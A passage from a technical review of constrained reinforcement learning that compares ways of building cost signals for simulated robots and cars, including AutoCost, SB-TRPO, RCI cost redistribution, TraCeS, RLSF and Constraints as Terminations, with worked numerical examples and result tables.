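| Starts 2.0 m away, passes a hazard at 0.5 m, stops 2.0 m beyond it | No | 1.5 | 0 |
| Passes two hazards in the same way | No | 3.0 | 0 |
| Starts 2.0 m away, drives through a hazard, stops 2.0 m beyond it | Yes | 2.0 | 0 |
| Starts 1.0 m away, drives through a hazard, stops 2.0 m beyond it | Yes | 1.0 | −1.0 |

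Under the one-sided cost, two lawful passes incur a higher total cost than driving straight through a hazard, so a limit of 2.5 would rule out the lawful trip and allow the unlawful one. A limit of 0 rules out every violation that starts from outside a hazard, but it also rules out every move toward a hazard. A robot can hardly reach a goal on a cluttered floor without moving closer to some hazard.

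PPO-Lagrangian's policy earned satisfactory reward, so it must have approached hazards and presumably exceeded the limit of zero on the distance cost. It did well because PPO-Lagrangian weighed the cost against the task reward instead of enforcing the designer's limit. The same cost function was too strict for one algorithm and about right for the other, so these results are a poor basis for reusing it elsewhere.

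He and colleagues also tested the two-sided cost, and neither algorithm reached zero violations. They attribute this to negative costs making a limit of zero meaningless, and the last row of the table shows how. The negative costs offset positive ones much as they do in potential-based shaping, but this formula has no term for the violation itself, so nothing is left once they cancel. In a third attempt, they assigned a cost of 1 to any step that didn't take the robot farther away. CPO reached zero violations and PPO-Lagrangian nearly did, but both lost most of their reward.

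Achiam and colleagues had already used CPO with a dense cost less crude than distance. They trained a model to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and added this probability to the true cost. The sum is never less than the true cost, so a policy that keeps the sum within a limit also keeps the true cost within it. In their tests, adding the probability made up for nearly all of CPO's approximation errors, although CPO almost met the limit without it.

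A robot that passes a hazard under good control incurs little cost under this scheme, but the bias remains. A predicted risk of 2% at each of 50 steps adds a total of 1 to the cost, as much as an actual violation.

### Searching for a cost function

He and colleagues concluded that writing a good cost by hand is too difficult, and AutoCost, their method, searches for one automatically. It adds a learned cost $c_\theta$ to the true cost $c$ and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

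$$\min_\theta\; J_c(\pi_\theta)\quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\;\;\text{subject to}\;\;J_{c+c_\theta}(\pi)\le 0.$$

The agent trains on the sum of the two costs, but the AutoCost search scores the finished agent only on true violations. AutoCost therefore selects a cost by whether training on it produces a safe policy, whereas methods that learn a cost from labelled runs select one that agrees with the labels.

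The learned cost is a tiny neural network. It takes eight readings from the sensor that detects hazards, passes them through four hidden units and outputs one number, for a total of 41 parameters. The search goes as follows:

1. The software creates 50 cost functions with random parameters.
2. It trains one agent with CPO and one with PPO-Lagrangian on each cost function, and averages their true violations after training.
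3. It keeps the best 10%. If more than 10% have no violations, it keeps those with the highest task reward.
4. It creates the next 50 by adding random noise to the survivors' parameters or rescaling them, and returns to step 2.

He et al. ran the search with the Point robot on the goal task with hazards. No cost function in the first generation led to zero violations, but more and more did in later generations. They selected the zero-violation cost function that gave the highest reward, then used it unchanged with pillars in place of hazards and on the box-pushing task. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both reached zero violations in all of these environments with the learned cost added, and neither did so with the true cost alone. The results were the same with the Car robot. With Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, while CPO never learned the task, with or without the learned cost.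 Reward was usually somewhat lower with the learned cost than without it.

A map of the winning cost function shows that it penalizes the robot only near a hazard, so it is a safety margin that a designer could also have drawn by hand. He et al. tried hand-drawn margins of several sizes, and the one labeled "3x" also brought violations to zero, but with much lower reward. The margin seems to make the robot safe, and the search finds one that reduces reward less. Agents trained on the learned cost alone had far fewer violations than agents trained on the true cost alone, but they didn't reach zero, so the true cost still matters.

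The network's output unit is a sigmoid, which is always above zero, so no policy can bring the combined cost down to the limit. None did in the experiments. In that respect the learned cost works like a negative limit, but it also gives the robot information about where the danger is. Because the limit is never met, PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier on the cost keeps rising, so the balance between safety and reward may depend on how long training lasts.

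Each generation of the search requires 100 complete training runs, and in each run an initially untrained agent breaks the rule while it learns. He and colleagues don't give the total number of steps, but the search took 54.1 hours, compared with 3.8 hours for an ordinary experiment in the same environment. They could train only half of each generation at a time. If each half took about 3.8 hours, the search covered seven generations, or 700 training runs.

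A search this large is not worth running for a dense cost that speeds up only one run, and it would be infeasible on a physical robot. It makes more sense in simulation, when many later runs can share the cost function. The transfer results support such reuse, but only within Safety Gym, and He and colleagues say that the cost function depends on that benchmark's features.

### Keeping the sparse cost and changing the algorithm

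Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, decided against distance costs because such costs require knowledge of each task. They kept a cost of 1 or 0 but applied the limit to each state instead of the whole episode. A near-zero limit on an episode with thousands of steps is easy to break, and it is hard to tell which actions broke it. They used a cost critic to estimate the discounted future cost in each state and required that estimate to stay below 0.1.

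With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation that is certain to occur 100 steps ahead has a discounted cost of 0.37, so the state counts as unsafe long before the accident. The critic in effect turns the sparse cost into a dense one, without a built-in preference for keeping away from hazards. If it has learned correctly, it predicts a low cost where the robot can safely pass close to a hazard.

On a Safety Gym task with the Point robot, an agent without any constraint broke the rule at 5.4% of steps. A Lagrangian method with one multiplier for all states reduced this to 2.5%, and a method that learns a separate multiplier for each state reduced it to 1.8%, so neither came close to eliminating violations. Average reward fell from 13.7 without a constraint to 12.3 with the single multiplier and 9.7 with separate multipliers.

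*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) examines why existing algorithms do so badly when any violation is unacceptable, and attributes this to CPO's recovery step. In a small example, one action leads to a second choice between a safe, rewarding option and one that incurs a cost. The best policy takes that action and then chooses the safe option. CPO's quickest way to reduce cost is to avoid the second choice altogether, and it never learns to take the first action more often than it did at the start. If it began by taking that action half the time, it gets at most half the possible reward.

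SB-TRPO requires less cost reduction per update than CPO. It computes the largest cost reduction available close to the current policy, requires a fixed share of it (75% in the main experiments), and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. With a share of 100%, the idealised method is the same as CPO.

Wagner and colleagues trained SB-TRPO and ten other algorithms for 20 million steps on Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym. They used the levels with the most obstacles and set the other algorithms' cost limit to zero. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of episodes without a violation, then the average reward, counting the reward of any episode with a violation as zero.

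| Robot and task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 99%, 7.5 | 86%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 |
| Point, push | 79%, 0.33 | 59%, −0.29 | 77%, −1.2 |
| Point, goal | 68%, 1.6 | 47%, 1.3 | 86%, −1.3 |
| Car, goal | 66%, 1.4 | 45%, 1.2 | 82%, −0.73 |

CPO was the safest on the two goal tasks but got less reward than a robot would by standing still. SB-TRPO got the most reward of the three on those tasks but broke the rule in about one episode in three. When allowed a cost of up to 15, the older algorithms became less safe on the easier tasks with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, they gained a modest amount of reward but became clearly less safe.

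Wagner et al. attribute part of the remaining gap to sparse cost signals and to noisy gradient estimates from limited samples, since all the algorithms share these problems. They didn't test a dense cost, so their results don't show how much of the gap it would close. The zero violations reported by He et al. aren't directly comparable, because the environments and training settings differ. Even the near-perfect scores are imprecise, because they come from only the last 50 episodes of each of five runs. A policy that breaks the rule in 1% of episodes has about an 8% chance of completing all 250 without a violation.

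### Warnings from a vision-language model

A camera image may show a coming collision well before the simulator records a cost. To supply such a warning, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description, with descriptions of safe and dangerous driving. The safe-driving score added a small bonus to the reward, and the dangerous-driving score entered the update of PPO-Lagrangian's Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on cost. The true cost stayed the same.

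The method was tested in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and in a simpler environment in which a car has to reach a goal. The limit on the average cost of an episode was 25, and an episode counted as catastrophic if its cost exceeded 100. The table shows the percentage of catastrophic episodes.

| Environment | Training runs per method | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 3 | 14.0 | 32.7 |
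| MetaDrive, medium | 5 | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| MetaDrive, hard | 10 | 31.6 | 19.4 |
| Car reaching a goal | 6 | 13.2 | 12.7 |

The gain of 12.2 percentage points on the hard setting is statistically detectable, but its size is uncertain because two sets of runs with the same configuration differed by 8.2 points there. Some of the gain may come from the car driving less. With the CLIP scores, 28.6% of episodes on the hard setting had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without them. One possible explanation is that the car can collect a bonus without making progress, but the experiments don't establish the cause.

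Tetteh and Fleming then used a simulated racing track to check whether the scores gave warning of a collision. They compared scores from 1 to 40 steps before a collision with scores at other times. None of the scores rose before contact. On average the scores, including the one for danger, were lower than at other times.

The Lagrange multiplier update averaged the danger score over a whole round of training, which discarded the timing, so even a perfect warning would not have helped. The effect was also tiny: the average score was 0.624, the reference level 0.5 and the weight 0.01, so the term tightened the limit of 25 by about $0.01\times0.124\approx0.001$. The term therefore did not cause the safety improvement on the hard setting.

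A low cost can also be misleading on the racing track. In 1,000 test episodes, no car completed even the first of the route's seven stages. Across methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.98 with distance driven, so the policies with the lowest costs were largely those that moved least. The CLIP method also looked safer than one PPO-Lagrangian baseline but less safe than another with more closely matched settings.

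### Running totals and heavier penalties

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent more information without penalizing distance. It adds the cost so far to the state, so the agent knows how much of its budget remains. The agent receives no penalty while the total cost stays within the budget. At the step where the total exceeds the budget, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the whole total, and after that it receives a penalty for each further cost as it occurs.

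Suppose the budget is 2 and a robot crosses three pits with costs of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.1. The first brings no penalty. The second raises the total cost to 2.5, which exceeds the budget, so the robot receives a penalty of $2.5\lambda$. The third adds $1.1\lambda$. With $\lambda$ fixed, the penalties add up to $\lambda$ times the total cost of the run, after a correction for discounting. The large penalty comes when the robot exceeds the budget, and the best move from a given square can depend on the cost it has already accumulated.

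On an 8-by-8 grid with pits and a budget of 2, both of Jiang and colleagues' algorithms met the limit after about 1,000 episodes. A competing method earned more reward but had more than twice the allowed cost. The new objective differs somewhat from the original because it penalizes each run that goes over budget, whereas the usual limit applies to the average. With a very large $\lambda$, no run may exceed the budget. The designer also has to tune $\lambda$ for each environment.

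The method is less useful for a rule that allows no violations. The first violation exceeds a budget of zero, so the formula reduces to a fixed penalty on the sparse cost. Results can be very sensitive to the weight of a fixed penalty. When Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to run in a circle within a safe area, a penalty weight of 1 led to huge costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

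Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* shows a similar jump in SafeLife, a grid world where agents build or remove patterns of living cells and should leave other patterns undisturbed. In the removal task, a small penalty for side effects made little difference. At a weight of about 0.35, task performance fell quickly, and side effects dropped towards zero only after that. During this transition, both performance and safety were poor, so there was no good compromise.

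Building patterns was harder. The combined score for this task is up to 100 points for doing it quickly, minus 200 times the side effects. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 0, and every trained agent in the sweep scored below 0.

In a third task, agents had to find an exit and could go through either an area of fragile patterns or a robust area, where new random patterns soon hid any damage. Larger penalties reduced side effects, but the agents did not reliably choose the robust area at any setting.

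## Highway driving and robot control from one stop label per episode

A distance penalty requires a designer who knows where the danger is and a sensor that can measure how far away it is. Often the only evidence of danger is that a supervisor stopped the run. Gelo and colleagues use these stops as labels in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded runs. Their method, Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI), converts each run's single label into a cost for every step, then trains an ordinary constrained algorithm on those costs.

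### Spreading one label over a run

A person or a monitoring program first gives each recorded run a cost $C$ of 1 if it contains an unsafe step and 0 if it doesn't, and cuts unsafe runs off at the first unsafe step. A sequence model, a neural network that reads a run one step at a time, then learns to predict $C$. If $\hat C_t$ is its prediction after $t$ steps, the cost of step $t$ is the change in the prediction:

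$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1},\qquad \hat C_0=0.$$

The last step, $T$, also receives a correction of $C-\hat C_T$ for whatever the model got wrong.

Suppose two recorded drives are the same for the first three steps, and at step 3 the car pulls in close behind a truck. In the first drive, the car keeps accelerating and gets too close at step 5. In the second, it brakes at step 4 and drops back.

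| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drive, prediction | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.90 | | |
| Unsafe drive, cost | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.10 | 1 |
| Safe drive, prediction | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 | | |
| Safe drive, cost | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0 |

Pulling in behind the truck immediately adds a cost of 0.40 in both drives, and braking removes most of it. Under the original label, the unsafe drive would have had zero cost until step 5. The calculation is the same as in potential-based shaping, with the prediction as the potential. The potential is zero before the first step and after the last, so the total costs don't change and the designer can keep the same cost limit.

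Gelo and colleagues call costs like these return-equivalent because they add up to the original label on every run. Every policy therefore keeps the same expected cost, so the same policies meet the limit and the same one is best. This holds no matter how bad the sequence model is. A model that always predicts 0 leaves the whole cost on the last step, and one that puts the cost of every unsafe run on the first step also satisfies the theorem. Any gain in learning speed, however, does depend on the model's quality.

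The idea comes from *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which developed it for delayed rewards. If each step's reward equals the change in the expected total, the expected future reward is zero, so the agent can judge an action by averaging its immediate rewards instead of waiting for the end of the episode. With RUDDER, PPO learned faster on 32 of 52 Atari games and slower on the other 20. Its final scores were higher on 29 games and lower on 23. The gains were clearest in games with a long delay between an action and its reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that redistributing rewards can also add spurious signals.

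Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a problem they call "explaining away," which also applies to stop labels. The last state of an unsafe drive shows another vehicle right next to the car, so a model can predict the label correctly from that state alone, which again puts the whole cost on the last step. They counter this by giving the network the differences between consecutive steps as input. RCI seems exposed to the problem because its training objective scores only the prediction for the complete run. However, in the highway runs that Gelo and colleagues plot, the costs rise before the violation.

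Redistributed costs also depend on history. A step may receive a negative cost because the car was in danger a moment earlier, while the same step receives zero cost in a drive that was safe throughout. RUDDER's ideal redistribution depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. RCI's critic receives only the current state and action, so it learns an average of the costs that different histories give the same step.

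### A car and a robot arm

Gelo and colleagues recorded 5,000 episodes for each of two simulated tasks. In the first, a car drives on a multilane highway, and its reward depends only on forward speed. A step is unsafe if the car comes within 0.2 units of another vehicle. In the second, a robot arm with seven joints moves its hand to a target, and a step is unsafe if the hand enters a spherical hazard zone. The recordings came from PPO policies trained only for reward, so the cars crashed often and the arm did not avoid the hazard. For the main highway results, half of the drives came instead from a policy that acted at random.

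They compared RCI with three alternatives, all built on BCQ-Lagrangian, an offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions and adjusts a multiplier on cost. The first alternative ignored safety. The second, Sparse, used the original label at the last step. The third, Hazard, used a classifier that adds the probability that a state and action occur somewhere in an unsafe run to the probability that they are the point where the supervisor stopped it. For each method, the researchers tried several cost limits and tested the policy with the fewest violations in 1,000 new episodes.

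Gelo and colleagues report a roughly fivefold reduction in violations across the two tasks. On the highway, RCI's reward did not differ significantly from the reward of the policy that ignored safety ($p=0.35$), but with only five training runs per method, the test could easily miss a moderate loss of reward. The comparison also uses the best limit for each method. Someone with only the recordings would have to choose the limit without seeing which policy broke the rule least.

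The improvement held whether the recordings came from trained drivers, random drivers or a mixture. Gelo and colleagues then tested the effect of label errors. In one test, they moved each stop point by up to 15 steps in either direction. In the other, they flipped the labels of a random 20% of runs, which marked some crashes as safe and gave some safe drives a stop at a random moment. Violations rose more sharply for Sparse and Hazard than for RCI, probably because the sequence model fits all the runs together, so one wrong label changes its predictions only a little. Each of these tests used three training runs per condition.

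Maps of the learned critics suggest why RCI did better even though Sparse has the same best policy in theory. The Sparse critic predicted a high cost only at the violation and almost none in nearby positions that were already dangerous. The Hazard critic predicted danger in a small area around the violation. With RCI, the predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic and extended back along the paths that led there.

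At a strict limit, the RCI car stayed far from other vehicles and then left the highway. The stop labels record only closeness to other vehicles, and the reward depends only on speed, so neither discourages leaving the highway. RCI preserved this omission in the objective. At a more moderate limit, the car stayed on the road and kept moving forward. The arm likewise steered around the hazard at a moderate limit but gave up much of the task at a strict one.

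### What discounting does to the guarantee

The proof that the best policy stays the same sums costs without discounting. Arjona-Medina and colleagues state this assumption and set $\gamma=1$ for their algorithms. Gelo and colleagues define the constraint with a discount factor below 1 and discount future values in their update rule, but their proof uses undiscounted sums. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 100 has a weight of 0.37, which rises to 0.61 if RCI moves the cost to step 50. The discounted totals then no longer match, so the proof doesn't cover the discounted case.

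The mismatch can change which of two policies counts as safer. Suppose driver A never breaks the rule, but in every run it closes in on a truck at step 50 and drops back at step 100. The model learned from reckless drivers, so its prediction rises from 0 to 0.4 and then returns to 0. Driver B breaks the rule at step 100 in one run out of ten, and the prediction in that run jumps from 0 to 1 at step 50. In the other nine runs, B stays far from traffic and the prediction stays at 0.

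| | Runs that break the rule | Discounted cost, original label | Discounted cost, RCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 0% | 0 | 0.096 |
| Driver B | 10% | 0.037 | 0.061 |

RCI adds a cost for driver A and subtracts it fifty steps later. Discounting shrinks the later subtraction more, so A is left with a positive cost for a danger that never led to anything. A limit of 0.08 would accept both drivers under the original label, but under RCI it accepts B and rejects A. Discounting therefore restores some of the distance penalty's bias against lawful close passes.

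The repair is to use the discounted form of shaping:

$$\tilde c_t=\gamma\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1}\ \text{ for } t<T,\qquad \tilde c_T=C-\hat C_{T-1}.$$

The discounted sum is then exactly $\gamma^T C$, the same as for the original label. An appendix to *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* (2026) proves a more general version. It divides a run into segments and shows that the best policies stay the same if the redistributed and original rewards have the same discounted sum in every segment.

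The error may be small in Gelo and colleagues' experiments. Moving a cost by ten steps changes its weight by only about 10%, and their results compare actual violations, which don't depend on the proof. The error would matter more in episodes with hundreds of steps between a warning sign and the violation, which are also where redistribution can help most.

### Multiplying instead of adding

*TraCeS*, by Low, Gong and Kumar, gets per-step costs from coarse labels in a different way. Its agent trains in a simulator and can request labels for new runs. A label records only whether a run has been acceptable up to some step, and the agent isn't given the underlying cost or the limit. The method assumes that once a run becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable.

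A recurrent network reads the run and produces a factor $P_t$ between 0 and 1 at each step. The product of the factors so far is the predicted probability that no violation has happened yet. For the drive that ended too close to the truck, the factors might be 1, 0.95, 0.5, 1 and 0.2, whose product is 0.095. The cost of a step is $-\log P_t$, which turns the product into a sum:

$$0+0.05+0.69+0+1.61=2.35=-\log 0.095.$$

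These costs are never negative, so braking can't cancel an earlier cost. With an accurate network there would be no earlier cost to cancel, because the *TraCeS* network estimates whether a violation has already happened, whereas RCI's model forecasts whether the run will end in one. Pulling in behind the truck makes a violation more likely but isn't one, so a perfect *TraCeS* network would give step 3 a factor of 1 and put the whole cost on step 5. At its best, then, the method recovers something like an indicator cost, and the cost critic still has to learn what led to the violation. In Low and colleagues' plots, the learned cost does tend to peak near the violation.

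The product comes from an earlier method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), which learns from labels on whole runs or segments. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) introduced it in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. They found the product hard to train on directly, because multiplying many probabilities gives a number close to zero and makes updates unstable. They switched to a simpler task, in which each step takes the label of its segment and a classifier learns to tell steps labelled safe from steps labelled unsafe. A step then has a cost of 1 if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Low and colleagues keep the product but work with logarithms, and they cap the cost of any one step at 7.

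To connect these costs to a limit, they ask for a policy whose runs are acceptable at least 90% of the time. Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_t P_t\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log P_t\Big].$$

If the right-hand side is at least $\log 0.9$, the left-hand side is too, so it is enough to keep the expected total of $-\log P_t$ at or below $-\log 0.9\approx0.105$. Any constrained algorithm can use this limit.

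The bound is stricter than the 90% target. Suppose the network gives acceptable runs a probability of 1 and unacceptable runs 0.01. Each unacceptable run then has a cost of 4.6, so the limit of 0.105 allows only 2.3% of runs to be unacceptable, instead of 10%. The lower the probability the network gives to unacceptable runs, the fewer of them the limit allows. Low and colleagues also derive a bound on this gap, but it becomes extremely loose for long runs, and they treat it as a worst-case diagnostic.

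Jensen's inequality does not protect against errors in the network. An unacceptable run that the network rates at 0.95 has a cost of only 0.05, so a policy could produce only such runs and stay within the limit. Discounting the sum would also weaken the limit for late violations, as it does with a terminal cost.

Labels are expensive, so Low and colleagues request them for the runs where the network's predictions are least certain. The network also outputs a measure of spread for each step. They divide the standard deviation of a run's total cost by its mean and label the runs with the highest ratios. With 1,000 labelled runs on each of twelve tasks, this method kept the average cost within the limit of 25 on all twelve. Choosing runs at random met the limit on ten tasks but exceeded it on two, a hopping robot (31.1) and a rolling ball (30.8).

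### One label at the end, or one every twenty steps

Two of the *TraCeS* tasks use simulated robots called Ant, which has four legs, and HalfCheetah, which has two. Each has to run as fast as possible for 1,000 steps under a speed limit. The hidden cost is the number of steps above the speed limit, and a run becomes unacceptable when that number passes 25. In the main experiments the agent received a label every 20 steps, or 50 per run. Low and colleagues also tested sparser labels, including a single label at the end of the run.

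| Training signal | Labelled runs | Ant: reward | Ant: cost | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost and limit (PPO-Lagrangian) | none | 3,313 | 14.4 | 3,008 | 2.1 |
| Label every 20 steps | 4,657 (Ant), 2,749 (HalfCheetah) | 2,885 | 19.5 | 2,372 | 22.4 |
| Label every 20 steps | 1,000 | 2,522 | 16.3 | 2,086 | 21.3 |
| Label every 100 steps | 1,000 | 2,803 | 14.0 | 1,991 | 22.6 |
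| One label at the end | 5,000 | 2,519 | 16.6 | 1,530 | 50.8 |

With only the final label, HalfCheetah's average cost rose from 22.4 to 50.8, twice the limit, and its reward also fell by about a third. The outcome varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 51.6. Ant stayed within the limit and lost 13% of its reward. The other two tasks in the terminal-only test ended at 26.6, slightly over the limit, and 6.2, far below it.

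Different label counts make this comparison less direct. The terminal-only test labelled more HalfCheetah runs than the main experiment (5,000 against about 2,750), but the main experiment had 50 labels per run, or about 137,000 in total. The fairest comparison is with the row for a label every 100 steps, which used 10,000 labels on 1,000 runs. That is only twice as many labels as the terminal-only test and a fifth as many runs, yet HalfCheetah stayed within the limit with a higher reward. Knowing roughly when the violation happened seems to have helped HalfCheetah more than seeing more runs.

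Once a run becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable, so a person who can replay it can find the interval in which this happened without judging all fifty checkpoints. They check whether the run was still acceptable halfway through, then keep halving the remaining stretch, which takes six questions in total.

The constraint requires 90% of runs to be acceptable, and an average below 25 doesn't establish that. With an average of 22.4, many runs could still be above 25. The networks in the main experiments also had a warm start from training on existing recordings, which the label counts leave out. When Low and colleagues started from an untrained network instead, both robots still met the limit, but HalfCheetah's reward fell to 1,935.

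A HalfCheetah agent can learn from one label per episode under a stricter rule that allows no steps above the speed limit. Chirra and colleagues trained one this way with RLSF. It broke the rule on 0.06% of steps and earned a reward of 2,113, compared with 2,787 for the best run of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. The difference in the rule may explain much of the difference in outcome. When no speeding is allowed, an acceptable label means that all 1,000 steps were within the limit, but when 25 speeding steps are allowed, it doesn't show that any particular step was. An unacceptable label is also harder to learn from under the 25-step rule, because the violation depends on the total number of speeding steps rather than on any single one.

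In RLSF's driving tasks, Chirra and colleagues had to label every step, because the untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have received the same label. They also labelled every step in tasks where the robot touched small obstacles only briefly. So the favourable result with whole-episode labels comes from tasks in which the early policy sometimes produced an acceptable run.

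Nearly all the labels in these experiments came from software that knew the true cost. In one small test, a person watched HalfCheetah and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled runs, *TraCeS* kept it upright in 20 of 30 test runs, compared with 15 for RLSF and 10 for a simpler baseline. Thirty runs are too few to tell with any confidence whether *TraCeS* is better than RLSF.

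### Blame by association

All these methods learn which steps tend to occur in unsafe runs, but a step can occur in many unsafe runs without causing the violations. The problem is clearest in RLSF. Suppose every car joins the highway by the same slip road and 60% of the labelled runs end in a violation. The slip road then appears in more unsafe runs than safe ones, so RLSF gives it a cost of 1, and even a perfect driver incurs that cost. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough data, errors of this kind can only make the learned cost too high. A policy that meets the limit under the learned cost therefore also meets it under the true one, but it may be overcautious. The error is guaranteed to disappear only if every step is labelled.

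More labels would help if they included safe drives along the slip road, but RLSF requests labels only for runs with enough unfamiliar states, so a safe drive along a familiar route may never be labeled. RCI and *TraCeS* handle this example better. RCI penalizes every car at the start and later removes the penalty for the safe ones, and *TraCeS* can give the slip road a factor near 1 because acceptable runs contain it too.

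They are more vulnerable to a habit that only bad drivers have. Suppose the reckless drivers in the recordings flash their headlights just before they cut in. RCI's model may raise its prediction by 0.5 at the flash and by 0.5 at the manoeuvre, which gives the right total for every recorded run. But it would then predict only 0.5 for a policy that cuts in without flashing, which is just as dangerous. The correction at the last step would restore the missing 0.5 if the supervisor labelled the new run, but in offline learning nobody does. This is the two-stage design that Chen and colleagues warned about, and return equivalence on the recorded runs doesn't remove the risk. *TraCeS* can obtain a label for the new run if it selects that run for labelling.

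Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that RCI finds "statistical, not causal" associations and identifies risky situations rather than the actions that cause the harm. Fewer labels make it harder to tell the two apart. On Walker2d, another two-legged robot, labelling every 100 steps instead of every 20 lowered *TraCeS*'s reward from 1,657 to 1,380 and raised its cost from 22.6 to 28.0. Low and colleagues suggest that the network then has fewer acceptable stretches from the same run to compare with the bad ones, so it confuses incidental behaviour with the cause.

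Luck can also lead to misplaced blame. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, built a small test in which the first action chooses one of two branches. On one branch the last action determines the reward, and on the other a coin flip does. None of the established methods they examined, including RUDDER, assigned credit correctly on both branches. On the highway, if another driver swerves without warning, RCI's prediction jumps and the cost is assigned to whatever the car was doing at the time. If the predictions are right on average, the errors from good and bad luck cancel over many runs, so they add noise rather than bias. But this noise matters when violations are rare. Li, Lee and Bareinboim address the problem by estimating how the run would have turned out with different actions, though they tested this only on problems small enough for a table.

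An agent can also exploit a learned signal, just as it can a hand-written one. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied rewards learned from people's comparisons between runs. Irrelevant features, inconsistent answers and missing information all made the learned reward worse. Agents that optimised such a reward moved into situations unlike the training data, where they scored highly on the learned reward but poorly on the true one.

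A cost model can rank all the runs correctly and still be wrong about whether a policy meets the cost limit. Suppose a policy produces five runs with true costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, and the model estimates them at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The true average is 10 but the estimated average is 3, so the policy seems to meet a limit of 5. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that this fault is common in costs learned from comparisons, because one accident often leads to more and a few runs end up with extremely high costs. During training, they push the estimated costs of unsafe runs further above the limit.

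Errors in the critic add to errors in the cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes how states with an underestimated cost look "deceptively safe" and attract an agent in search of reward. The agent encounters these errors more often than it would by chance because it prefers actions whose cost the critic has set too low. BCQ-Lagrangian limits this by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions, for which there is at least some evidence, but this makes the policy depend on the recordings. Gelo and colleagues warn that the policy may become overcautious if most of the recordings are unsafe, and that with few safe runs, the data may not determine what a good policy would do.

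## Walking robots: lost future reward as the penalty

A designer can also penalize a violation without choosing a penalty value, by taking away the reward the agent could still have earned. Suppose the room-crossing robot earns a reward of 1 at every step until it enters the forbidden zone, and nothing after that. It loses 40 if it enters at step 60 of 100, but only 5 if it enters at step 95.

Training episodes for simulated walking robots commonly end when the robot falls, so the penalty for falling is the loss of future reward. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021), two algorithms learned to walk only when a loose rule of this kind, such as a minimum height for the centre of mass, ended the episode. The rule keeps the agent from exploring the many states in which it is lying on the floor.

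An untrained robot that can obey one loose limit for a while still can't obey dozens of strict ones. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) trains a four-legged robot to respect more than 60 limits on joint torques, speeds, contact forces and posture. If an untrained robot met each of 60 limits 95% of the time, independently, it would meet all of them at only 5% of steps. Under hard termination, the other 95% of steps would earn no reward and cut off all future reward. A slight violation would then score the same as a dangerous one, and the robot would get no signal about how to return within its limits.

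### Losing part of the future

Their method, Constraints as Terminations, ends future reward with a probability $\delta$ that grows with the size of the violation. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\gamma\,(1-\delta_k)\Big)\,r_t\Big],\qquad \delta=\max_i\;p_i^{\max}\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{c_i^{+}}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\Big).$$

Here $c_i^{+}$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, or 0 if it is within the limit, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest termination probability the designer allows for that limit. The scale $c_i^{\max}$ follows the largest recent excess. After each batch of experience, the software updates it by

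$$c_i^{\max}\leftarrow\tau\,c_i^{\max}+(1-\tau)\max_{\text{batch}}c_i^{+},$$

with $\tau$ between 0 and 1.

The software multiplies the step's reward by $1-\delta$ and gives PPO the number $\delta$ in place of the usual yes-or-no signal that an episode is over. The simulated robot carries on, so it can still learn how to recover.

For example, the robot's torque limit is 3 newton-metres. Suppose the largest recent excess is 2 and $p^{\max}$ is 0.25. A joint that applies 3.5 newton-metres exceeds the limit by 0.5, so

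$$\delta=0.25\times\frac{0.5}{2}=0.0625.$$

If the rest of the run is worth 100, the robot loses 6.25 at a torque of 3.5 newton-metres and 25 at 5 newton-metres. If training later reduces the largest excess to 0.5 newton-metres, the robot loses 25 at 3.5 newton-metres. The penalty for a given excess therefore rises as the robot improves, whereas a Lagrange multiplier falls once the agent is within its limit.

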